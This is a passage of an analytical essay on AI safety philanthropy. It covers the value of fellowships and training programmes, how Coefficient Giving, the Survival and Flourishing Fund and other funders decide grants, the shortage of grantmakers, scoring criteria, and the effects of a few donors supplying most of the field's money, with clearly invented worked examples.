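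Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work. When she divided her time between capacity-building and technical grants in 2021, she thought the capacity-building team was several times as impactful as the technical one, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical opportunities have improved a lot since then. The right split of funding depends heavily on this comparison. Coefficient gave capacity building 43 per cent of its 2025 total, which was the right share if the next dollar would have done equal good there and elsewhere. If it would have done twice as much good in capacity building, the share should have been roughly 60 per cent, assuming logarithmic returns.

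The type of programme matters too. In Bergal's experience, a few books and videos reach huge audiences and most reach hardly anyone, whereas a fellowship or retreat can change people's careers even if it isn't exceptional. A funder who can't tell which book will succeed may therefore do better to fund events and training. In its call for capacity-building proposals, Open Philanthropy said it had already funded several technical alignment programmes, and that fields such as compute governance and information security might be relatively neglected.

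Governance programmes publish some figures on where their fellows go:

| Programme | What fellows do | Recent intake | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowship | Three months of supervised research in London or Washington | 81 in 2025, about 100 planned for 2026 | About 60% of alumni in a longer-term AI governance role a year later |
| GovAI research scholars | A year of research, sometimes with a secondment to government | 15 in 2025, 18–20 planned for 2026 | Moves to the AI Security Institute, a think tank and Microsoft |
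| Horizon Fellowship | Up to two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank | 35 in 2026 | All fellows placed, and "a large majority" stay in policy or public service |
| TechCongress | A term advising a congressional office or committee | 15 in 2026 | Placements only |

The Horizon results come from a Horizon job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate* (2026). The length of the fellowship comes from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's fellows work on biotechnology as well as AI, and the TechCongress fellows listed in *Where They're Serving* (2026) cover AI alongside subjects such as privacy and energy. Horizon's 100% placement rate refers to placements in the fellowship itself, so the share of fellows who stay afterwards is more useful.

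At GovAI's rate of 60 per cent, about 49 of its 81 fellows from 2025 would go on to longer-term roles. But GovAI chose them from 18,000 applications, and people that strong have good prospects without the fellowship. If two-thirds of the 49 would have found similar work anyway, the fellowship added about 16 people.

GovAI could estimate the true number by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60 per cent of fellows and 40 per cent of the near misses worked in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would probably account for about 20 percentage points. GovAI has just built its first full database of alumni careers, so it already has the data on fellows. The study would be cheap for a funder that spends $150 million a year on capacity building.

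### Are there enough posts and managers?

Applications to GovAI's seasonal fellowship nearly doubled in a year, from 9,700 to 18,000. GovAI also more than doubled the number of places, so applications per place fell slightly, from about 270 to about 220. With so many applicants for each place, adding places would probably achieve more than advertising the fellowship more widely.

More places help only if there is work for the fellows afterwards. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post from Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for programme managers, chiefs of staff and similar roles may attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five meet the core requirements. These figures come from the two organisations' own hiring and from anecdotes, and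 they were launching a training programme for the non-research roles. But 80,000 Hours gives a similar example. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it.

The value of a recruit depends on who would otherwise have done the job. Suppose a new researcher does 100 units of good a year in a post where the runner-up would have done 90. The recruit adds 10 units, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. If an operations post would otherwise have stayed empty, an equally productive recruit adds all 100. 80,000 Hours points out that the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often large, so an outstanding researcher can still add a great deal. The case for training more people is weakest when they would be competent but easy to replace.

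Managers are harder to produce. According to 80,000 Hours, the field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced researchers end up managing because nobody else can. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most such roles in weeks, while the judgement and contacts that senior roles need take years to develop. If they are right, a funder can relieve the shortage fastest by recruiting experienced managers from other fields. Some of this recruiting has begun. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, two members of the first group on the Kairos and Constellation programme were running a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who might switch to the field.

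Placement programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress temporarily avoid the shortage of posts because each fellowship includes a position in a policymaking office. The auditor fellowship in the $10 million example does not include a position. Of its 50 auditors, 20 would not have entered the profession without it. If only 60 per cent of those 20 find auditing work, the cost of each additional working auditor rises from $500,000 to about $833,000. An audit law would create jobs for the rest, so the fellowship is worth more to a funder who expects the campaign to succeed.

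### Researchers or policy staff?

The April post estimates that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other roles will train about 300. That is roughly seven or eight researchers for each person trained for another role, which is higher than Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate. Fellowships also tend to steer people who are open to several careers towards research, according to the post. Even at Pathfinder, a Kairos programme for students who run university groups, most participants intend to become researchers.

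The estimate doesn't separate technical work from governance. It counts the policy fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as research, and puts Horizon in the smaller group with programmes for journalists and entrepreneurs. It also counts people rather than their time, so a student in a remote mentorship counts as much as a Horizon fellow who spends two years in Congress. The imbalance is probably smaller in working time than in headcount.

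Kairos and Constellation claim that managers and organisers are scarcer than researchers, not that they are more valuable. Programmes have already started to respond. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is for people suited to operations, communications, management and policy engagement, and GovAI planned to open its part-time policy course to congressional and executive staff in the autumn. Kairos reports a major shift of effort towards non-research roles since April. The gap may already be closing, so funders should check that the April figures still hold before acting on them.

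### Is there time to train anyone?

The multiplier depends on long careers, and advanced AI may not leave time for them. Suppose AI will take over the researcher's field in three years. If the researcher spends the first year recruiting the friend, the two then do four years of work between them, compared with three if the researcher had worked alone. If the friend needs another year to become useful, the total falls to three and recruiting gains nothing, even if every other condition holds in full.

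Bergal replies that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She concedes that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for school pupils. Kairos (2026) used to estimate that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start immediately. The most promising participants are perhaps the top 10 per cent in its research mentorship and the top 30 per cent in Pathfinder, so the typical participant presumably takes longer. Kairos had $50 million to spend on early-career talent when it published the estimate.

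If some fellows become useful within months, the student fellowship would do some good even if AI arrived soon. The earlier scenario weighting gave it 0 units in that case. Giving it 1 unit raises the break-even chance of early arrival from 33 to 37.5 per cent, so faster training strengthens the case for the fellowship but doesn't settle it.

A commenter on Bergal's essay expects that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, however quickly they learn. He agreed that this applies much less to policy and communications. An official deciding whether to support an audit law will probably still want to talk to a person, so short timelines weaken the case for training junior researchers more than the case for training policy staff.

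### Growth, quality and shared opinions

Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its grant, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. Readers of the announcement warned that it was growing too fast and starting too many projects. Applications to its research mentorship rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many of the new ones were weaker. The number of strong applicants also rose, but more slowly. A lower average quality does little harm if Kairos can still find the strong applicants, but somebody has to read the other applications, and mentors' time is limited.

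Kairos has traced about 80 former participants to full-time jobs in organisations it regards as central to AI safety. It believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, because many had not dealt with any other programme. To match even the hypothetical auditor fellowship's $500,000 per person, the new grant would have to bring in 100 people who would not otherwise have joined.

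Some recruits may also end up speeding up AI development. One of Bergal's readers replied that a programme could still lower the ratio of people advancing AI to people working on safety. If there are 10,000 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second, adding 500 to each lowers the ratio from 10 to one to seven to one. But it also makes the first group 5 per cent larger, so this is reassuring only if the ratio matters more than the speed of progress. The same reader cited MATS data in which 78 per cent of alumni worked on alignment and 1.4 per cent on AI capabilities, or about 56 to one. A later comment from MATS put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs at eight to one. Governance fellows are less likely to build models, but some of GovAI's have gone to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where they could strengthen the company's safeguards or help it argue against regulation.

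Recruiting through a few channels can also fill a field with people who think alike. Of the nine career stories in Bergal's essay, three involve the AI safety community at Harvard and five involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. She picked the stories herself, and says newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. But Kairos is building a shared database of candidates that it hopes most employers in the field will use. This should make hiring quicker, but it could also spread one programme's poor opinion of a candidate to every employer that uses the database.

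Recruiting from a narrow group also creates political problems for AI governance. 80,000 Hours reports a criticism that the field has made political coordination harder by linking AI safety with liberal politics. Bergal wants more events that bring together people who disagree about AI, and Open Philanthropy's call suggested a conference for the AI safety and AI ethics communities and a retreat for law students. Neither event would do much to reach conservatives. Since Good Ventures has turned down some grants to conservative groups, other donors may be better placed to pay for recruiting on the American right.

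## How do the main funders decide in practice?

Funders use different procedures to turn their views about research, advocacy and training into grants. A group could win a large grant from one funder because a single adviser is enthusiastic, but get nothing from another because the other committee members aren't convinced. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's money, so its procedure affects the most applicants.

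### What Coefficient Giving wants to fund

In its early years, Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 post for the funder, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, gives the example of tighter regulation in America and Europe, which might make a catastrophe less likely or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

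Muehlhauser calls this problem "sign uncertainty". In his example, adding a 20 per cent chance of harm to a $1 million grant doubles the cost of each expected unit of good, from $25,000 to $50,000. That can put the grant below the funding bar even though its chance of success hasn't changed.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training, and for advice to governments. It also funded some advocacy, but only for goals it had come to believe were beneficial, and it had no settled list of such goals.

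The post's model of success came from nuclear weapons policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet arsenal, and the people who wrote its report briefed the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. However, a footnote adds that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it's unclear how much difference the foundations' money made.

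Coefficient now describes its aims more specifically. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, lists three: visibility (finding out what advanced AI systems can do and what dangers they pose), safeguards (technical and policy measures that prevent the worst outcomes), and capacity (the supply of people and institutions able to respond).

Each of the three audit proposals fits a different aim. The university's study would improve visibility, and under that aim Berger and Oehlsen mention research on how much access auditors need to a model. The campaign would add a safeguard, and they speak well of California's SB 53, which places safety duties on large developers. The fellowship would build capacity. But Berger and Oehlsen don't rank the aims or give them budgets, so the aims don't help anyone divide $10 million among the three proposals.

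Besides concentrating on catastrophes, Coefficient tries to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan cause and is usually sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks. It would probably not support a law requiring audits of hiring software for bias, for example, even if the law worked well. Coefficient also supports experts who disagree with it and with one another. It has funded the groups behind two papers that point in opposite directions on whether language models help people make pathogens.

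### A proposal's path

Until January 2026, anyone could apply for governance money through an open call. Coefficient Giving and its staff describe roughly these steps:

1. The applicant spends up to an hour on a short expression of interest, and staff aim to reply within three weeks.
2. If staff are interested, the applicant spends two to six hours on a full proposal and waits up to another three weeks.
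3. A grant investigator questions the applicant and often changes the plan or the budget.
4. The investigator recommends the grant to senior staff, who approve it conditionally or send it back for changes.
5. The grants team checks the legal details, and Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a funding partner.

Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's main partner, but more than 20 other donors had asked to hear about funding opportunities. In 2024, Coefficient Giving expected these donors to give over $50 million in total, although they declined most of its recommendations.

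Coefficient published six criteria for the call:

- **Theory of change:** whether the project has a plausible way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.
- **Track record:** whether the applicant has managed similar work or shows promise.
- **Strategic judgement:** whether the applicant decides well under uncertainty.
- **Project risks:** whether the applicant has noticed the main ways the project could fail or do harm.
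- **Cost-effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable for the goals, counting the time the project would take from other people.
- **Scale:** whether the size suits Coefficient, which typically starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

Staff look mainly at theory of change, track record and judgement when they read the expression of interest. They assess applications "holistically" and publish no weights for the criteria.

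In October 2024, Coefficient Giving announced that applications had overwhelmed its staff. Instead of closing the call, it raised the bar and warned that it would now turn away some proposals it would previously have pursued. The criteria themselves did not change while the call was open.

On these criteria, none of the audit applicants would be likely to get $10 million at once, because the usual limit for a new grantee is $4 million, or $2 million a year for two years. The university would have an advantage because Coefficient prefers researchers with a good record at an established institution. The fellowship also fits, since the call invited training programmes. The campaign is a less clear fit because the call's six subject areas include developing and vetting policies in detail, but not getting a bill passed. It would still have a chance, since Coefficient has funded advocacy groups.

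The funding bar is the least visible part of the process. Open Philanthropy's traditional standard, the "100x bar", was about $100 of benefit for each dollar spent. In 2020 it was still deciding what threshold to use for work on the long-term future. When Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme in October 2025, it promised to keep "the same high bar" but didn't give a number.

Coefficient Giving lets a programme officer make up to 10 per cent of their grants at their own discretion, with only basic checks, according to *Our Grantmaking So Far*. It also requires investigators to list personal relationships and financial interests that could bias them, because they often have close ties to the people they fund.

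A grantee that wants more money usually has to be investigated again, so every successful grantee adds to the next year's work. Open Philanthropy described the renewal investigation as similar to the original but more concerned with progress, and sometimes quicker. If 100 organisations have one-year grants, staff face 100 renewals a year. Two-year grants would halve that number but leave weak grantees funded for longer. When a renewable grant isn't renewed, at least some of Coefficient Giving's programmes often pay for one more year to soften the loss.

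### From judging applications to starting projects

Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026. It wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps themselves, and it hasn't decided when to open another governance call.

Muehlhauser, who directs the governance programme, explained the change in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted as lukeprog (2026). Besides judging proposals and renewing grants, his staff do active grantmaking, which means identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the new project start. They do more of it now because they expect advanced AI sooner and because they had received no good applications for many of the gaps. His examples include a scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying international agreements, and more specialist outside auditors. Someone at Coefficient could therefore be looking for a founder for an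 audit organisation while the three audit applicants have no open call for proposals to apply to.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes the work from Hazell's two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team. A grantmaker might write a plan for an organisation and pitch it to several possible founders, or persuade an existing grantee to take on something new. Hazell found that a week or so of shallow research into an unexplored area could reveal good opportunities. But the work is poorly defined and takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications.

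Active grantmaking also depends on whom the grantmaker knows. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, warns that a grantmaker may persuade someone to apply, find them unsuitable, and have to reject them. She also faults ordinary applications for requiring the same person to see what the field needs and be able to run the project. She proposes judging the project and the person separately. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something like this by paying $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and then helping to find someone to lead the work.

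Separating the idea from the founder would make some decisions easier, but a founder may not understand another person's idea or care about it as much as their own. One reader of lukeprog's post, who had done some incubation work, thought that people usually achieve more by starting one organisation themselves than by persuading others to start two.

### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each directs an average of roughly $17–33 million. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough either wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

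Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people working on AI safety, instead of with the amount of money. He assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 workers, or 28 per grantmaker. Many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and need no grant, and he expected established groups to need only a light review. On these assumptions, grantmakers don't look scarce.

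A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field with funding. Abramovitch answered that this could be almost anyone. He added that if money is plentiful and projects are few, some grantmakers should perhaps run projects themselves.

The two ratios are compatible. If each worker costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), $1 billion would support 5,000 people, far more than the 1,400 Abramovitch counted. There is more money than existing organisations can spend, so someone has to create new ones. Whether that calls for more grantmakers or more founders depends on how many founders one grantmaker can find. Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too, but says grantmakers can find more by searching for longer.

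A staff shortage also changes which grants a funder should choose. In this invented example, a small grant does three times as much good per dollar as a large one, but takes half as long to investigate, rather than a fifteenth.

| | Small grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $200,000 | $3 million |
| Good done | 6 units | 30 units |
| Good per $100,000 | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Staff time | 30 hours | 60 hours |
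| Good per hour if the money would otherwise do nothing | 0.20 units | 0.50 units |
| Good per hour if it would otherwise do 0.8 units per $100,000 next year | 0.15 units | 0.10 units |

Staff should work on the large grant if unspent money is worthless, but on the small one if they can spend the money nearly as well next year. Muehlhauser warns that without another grantmaker, millions will "just sit in an account for another year". The harm from that delay would depend on how much less the money could achieve a year later, and so partly on AI timelines.

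Another remedy is to investigate less. When a commenter asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour, Hazell replied that AI safety funders in general had already lowered their standards compared with a year earlier.

### Why did good groups still lack money?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted Muehlhauser's account. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary advisers spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same without more staff, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

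Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to reach Coefficient's bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
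- It is waiting in the queue for renewal or expansion.

Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, mostly within the past year.

More grantmakers would help a group that is waiting for review or whose needs have grown, but not one that falls below the funding bar. Without knowing how many groups fall into each category, outsiders can't tell how much of the funding gap comes from a lack of staff. Alexander's proposal also works better for some groups than others. A short review may be enough to justify giving METR, which has a long public record, another year of its current budget. It would be much less reliable for a new lobbying group that could damage relations with legislators.

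Muehlhauser suspected that SFF's advisers might have decided some cases differently if they had known what Coefficient knew. A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. That would cost little compared with hiring, though some of the information may be confidential.

Alexander also complained that charities plead for staff and then reject thousands of capable applicants. Muehlhauser replied that several of his team had joined straight from university or graduate school, and that Coefficient could take only as many junior staff as its managers could supervise.

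### How other AI safety funders reach a decision

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises individual donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn. According to the Longterm Wiki, six to 12 recommenders state how much they value funding each applicant, and an algorithm turns their answers into grants. The method favours projects that at least one recommender strongly supports.

In a simplified example, a donor gives three recommenders $200,000 each. For each audit proposal, the recommenders state how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do.

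| | Study | Campaign | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Recommender B | 7, 6, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 8, 6 |
| Recommender C | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Average | 6.7, 5.3, 4.0 | 3.3, 3.0, 2.3 | 6.7, 5.3, 4.0 |

The recommenders take turns allocating $100,000 where they think it will do the most good, given what the others have already allocated. A begins with the study (10). B chooses the fellowship (9) over a second $100,000 for the study (6), and C chooses the campaign (9). In the next round they make the same choices, so each proposal gets $200,000. If a committee had instead spent the $600,000 according to the average values, the study and the fellowship would have got $300,000 each and the campaign would have got nothing.

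The value a recommender assigns to a grant also depends on what other funders give. If the study already had $200,000 from elsewhere, A would value the next $100,000 for it at 6 and would start with the fellowship, which A values at 7.

The procedure suits projects that most people undervalue, which are what hits-based funders look for. It is riskier for projects that could do harm. Suppose A and B both thought the campaign would do 8 units of harm per $100,000. The average value of its first $100,000 would then be about minus 2, yet C would still give it $200,000. Grants can also vary a lot from year to year. If C isn't a recommender next time, the campaign may get nothing, even if it has done everything it promised.

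The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes smaller grants, has relied on averaging its managers' scores. One manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers can add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for a long time and later rose to 2.9. An application with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.7, so it would have passed under the old threshold and failed under the new one, whereas at SFF either of the two people who scored it 5 could have funded it.

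Longview Philanthropy advises donors, so a proposal its advisers like can still be turned down if it doesn't interest those donors. Longview publishes some of the questions it considers, and when it recommends a grant it gives donors numerical forecasts of the results. It told the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the lobbying group that closed in 2025, that CAIP was doing good work but that Longview's donors couldn't fund all of the more promising opportunities in AI policy.

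The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund avoids part of that difficulty by pooling donors' money in advance, so its managers don't have to find a new donor for each grant. This suits a fund that aims, as its name suggests, to act on opportunities that may not last. But donors have to trust the managers' judgement before they know which grants their money will fund.

### Funders with other aims

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Packard, launched Humanity AI with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, as much as Manifund expects from Macroscopic in 2026. The coalition works on democracy, education, culture, work and security, and wants the public to have more say in how AI develops.

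By this standard, an audit law might deserve support because it lets workers challenge the software that schedules their shifts, even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The auditor fellowship might recruit from trade unions and civil rights groups as well as engineering departments. A funder that counts only expected deaths would miss the value of either change. But the coalition's five areas have no common measure, so the foundations can't use them to work out whether another $1 million would do more for schools than for security. As with worldview diversification, they have to settle that by judgement or agreement. A danger such as loss of control over AI could also get little attention, because it isn't one of the five areas and would have to compete with other security problems.

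The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from its stake in OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation committed an initial $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against AI risks. Outsiders cannot check how it applies these aims until it publishes a list of its resilience grants.

The university's study of audit methods would fit the foundation's interest in technical solutions. The campaign for an audit law would put the foundation in a difficult position, because the law would impose costs on OpenAI, the source of its wealth. The foundation might still support such a law, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. But a company and its auditors can disagree about how strict the rules should be, so a campaign group that depended on the foundation would have trouble appearing independent.

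Government programmes have narrower eligibility rules. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, the pooled fund mentioned earlier, offers researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work on keeping advanced AI under control. The university could apply if its study tested ways to detect hidden faults in a model, though it would have to ask for much less than $10 million. The campaign would be ineligible because British government grants normally exclude spending on lobbying. That rule keeps taxpayers from funding political campaigns, but it also means that we can't infer from the programme's choices whether officials think advocacy is worthwhile.

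Unlike most charities, the institute can use results itself, because its staff test advanced models and can apply a better audit method directly. The earlier calculation for an audit law, in which each further step lowered the chance of success, would have fewer steps here.

### Do funders need formal criteria?

In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, accused AI safety funders of judging most governance applications informally and subjectively. He looked up the staff of five institutions (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF) and found almost nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. He argued that the funders also couldn't easily learn from experience, because nobody can count how many catastrophes a policy paper has prevented.

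Green-Lowe's main evidence was the rejections CAIP received. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, thought its lobbying record was not strong enough, and said that advocacy groups of its legal type faced an "especially high bar". Green-Lowe objected that the rejection email contained no scores and didn't explain where the bar was. He could connect the reasons to at most three of the six published criteria. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection without reasons.

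Green-Lowe previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the totals. He wants AI funders to publish similar scoring forms, but would let them override a score if they explained why in writing. He estimated that this would cost about half a per cent of a large funder's grants, or some $600,000 a year for a governance budget of just over $100 million.

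A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with a list of foundations that publish scoring forms. The manager also said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Another grantmaker had once favoured estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but came to think that this was too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses.

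Another objection was that applicants would pursue the score instead of the goal. If a funder gives points for meetings with Congress, a group can hold hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe would also give points for the quality of the meetings. He compares his forms to restaurant inspections, where a kitchen can't easily look clean without being clean. The comparison is weaker for advocacy, because even the person who ran a meeting may not know whether it changed an official's mind.

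Coefficient has published six criteria, and its investigators write up each grant on a standard internal template, so the charge that it has no formal criteria goes too far. But it publishes no weights for them, and applicants don't see the template, so Green-Lowe is right that applicants can't work out how Coefficient compares one proposal with another.

A scoring form would at least make that comparison visible. The invented scores below run from 0 to 5 on five of Coefficient's criteria. They leave out scale because all three applicants are requesting the same amount.

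| | Study | Campaign | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Track record | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategic judgement | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handling of risks | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total with theory of change and cost-effectiveness counted twice | 26 | 27 | 26 |

The campaign moves from last to first when the weights change. If a funder picks the study without writing down its weights, nobody can tell whether it values a safe record above a large possible effect or whether its staff, many of them former researchers, feel more comfortable with a university. If the weights were written down, the campaign group could challenge the choice, and it would know before applying that it should hire someone with a record of passing laws.

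The form could also mislead. Because it adds up the points, a good track record can make up for a theory of change that can't work, which is also a problem with informal ITN scoring. Totals also favour proposals that are fairly good at everything, like the fellowship here, while a funder looking for rare successes may prefer a proposal with obvious weaknesses and one exceptional strength. Scoring "strategic judgement" also doesn't make the assessment any less subjective.

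A funder could easily test how much this matters by having two investigators score the same 50 proposals separately before discussing them. If their totals were close, the form would be measuring something both could recognise. If they often differed by five or six points, an applicant's chances would depend heavily on which investigator scored the proposal, and the funder would have a reason to use more than one.

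Green-Lowe made his charge while Coefficient's governance call was still open. Now that the call has closed, a scoring form for applicants would cover a smaller share of Coefficient's grants. When staff choose the gap, design the project and recruit the founder, there may be no rival proposal to score. Kim reports from conversations with grantmakers that the major funders seem to have no explicit written strategy for judging proposals. For active grantmaking, a written strategy would matter more than a form, because outsiders could dispute the funder's choice of gaps before it recruited anyone to fill them.

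## What happens when a few donors supply most of the money?

Someone else may fill a gap that a small fund overlooks, but if Coefficient Giving overlooks one, there may be nobody else with enough money to fill it. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72 per cent of AI safety funding in 2025 and will supply 54 per cent in 2026. Funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal-sized funders. The equivalent number for 2026 is 3.0, even though that year's list has 13 funders. Each number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares.

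The apparent improvement depends on uncertain forecasts for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If the foundation made no AI safety grants this year and Longview repeated its 2025 total, Coefficient's share would be 68 per cent. Some smaller funders also draw on the same fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply Good Ventures' money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons.

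These figures cover all AI safety, and Manifund doesn't separate out governance. They also leave out foundations with other aims, such as the members of Humanity AI, so a group working on welfare software depends less on Coefficient than the shares suggest.

Judgement about what to fund may be even more concentrated than the money. Coefficient advises more than 20 other donors. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and that programme's former head joined the OpenAI Foundation in July. People in such a small circle probably hear about the same projects and share many of the same doubts.

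### How concentration changes what gets funded

Applicants adapt to the main funder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's best idea has a 10 per cent chance of being funded by Coefficient and its second-best idea has a 60 per cent chance. If Coefficient is the only funder, the group will propose the second-best idea. If a second funder has the opposite preferences, with a 60 per cent chance of funding the best idea and a 10 per cent chance of funding the second-best, each idea has a 64 per cent chance of being funded by at least one of them, and the group can propose its best idea.

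Coefficient now publishes a list of what it would like people to start. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, invites founders to create AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This is a sensible way to fill known gaps, but it gives founders who see different gaps a strong incentive not to say so.

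Applicants may also be careful about what they say in public. In October, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. It had also said it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Donors are entitled to such standards, but when a field has only a few large donors, each donor's view of acceptable speech affects many more people.

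Funders who rely on the same adviser can also overlook the same good ideas. If three funders each have an independent 30 per cent chance of overlooking an idea, all three will overlook it less than 3 per cent of the time, but if they all rely on one adviser, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognise that more capable AI systems had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

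Other donors may also treat one funder's refusal as a judgement of a group's quality. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and a funder supports 70 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A group that it refuses then has a 27 per cent chance of being good. If a second funder refuses the group only because the first one did, and a third mistakes this for two independent judgements, the third will put the chance at 12 per cent, even though the second refusal added no information. The first refusal may not have been about quality either. Muehlhauser's reasons why good groups lack money include a queue for review and a wish for more varied funders, neither of which should count against a group.

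Having more funders creates a different problem if they don't talk to one another. Suppose a neglected topic receives $2 million a year and five funders each decide to add $4 million. Each expects the total to reach $6 million. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would then do a third as much good as it does now. But the total reaches $22 million, and the next dollar does one-eleventh as much. Publishing plans may not prevent this. SFF expected to recommend $2–4 million in the "Freedom" track of its 2026 round but recommended $31 million.

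A few large funders can avoid that kind of crowding by talking to each other. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Funders duplicate less work when they know what the others are funding, but if they also share opinions of applicants, they are more likely to all reject the same ones.

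### What another donor's dollar is worth

Coefficient argues for new donors partly because Good Ventures passes over some grants, including some to conservative groups, and partly because some grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere. If a group limits Good Ventures to a share c of its budget, each dollar from other donors lets it accept c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from Good Ventures. That is $4 with a limit of 80 per cent, $1 at 50 per cent and 25 cents at 20 per cent. GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20 per cent of its operating expenses.

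A one-for-one match less than doubles the value of an outside dollar, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its own dollar on something else. Suppose the group does v units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit. The outside dollar does v units directly, and the matching dollar adds v − 1, so the total is 2v − 1. If v is 1, the match adds nothing. To reach the multiple of two to five that Coefficient quotes to outside donors, v must be between 1.5 and 3. If Good Ventures won't support the group, v must be between 2 and 5 to reach the same multiple.

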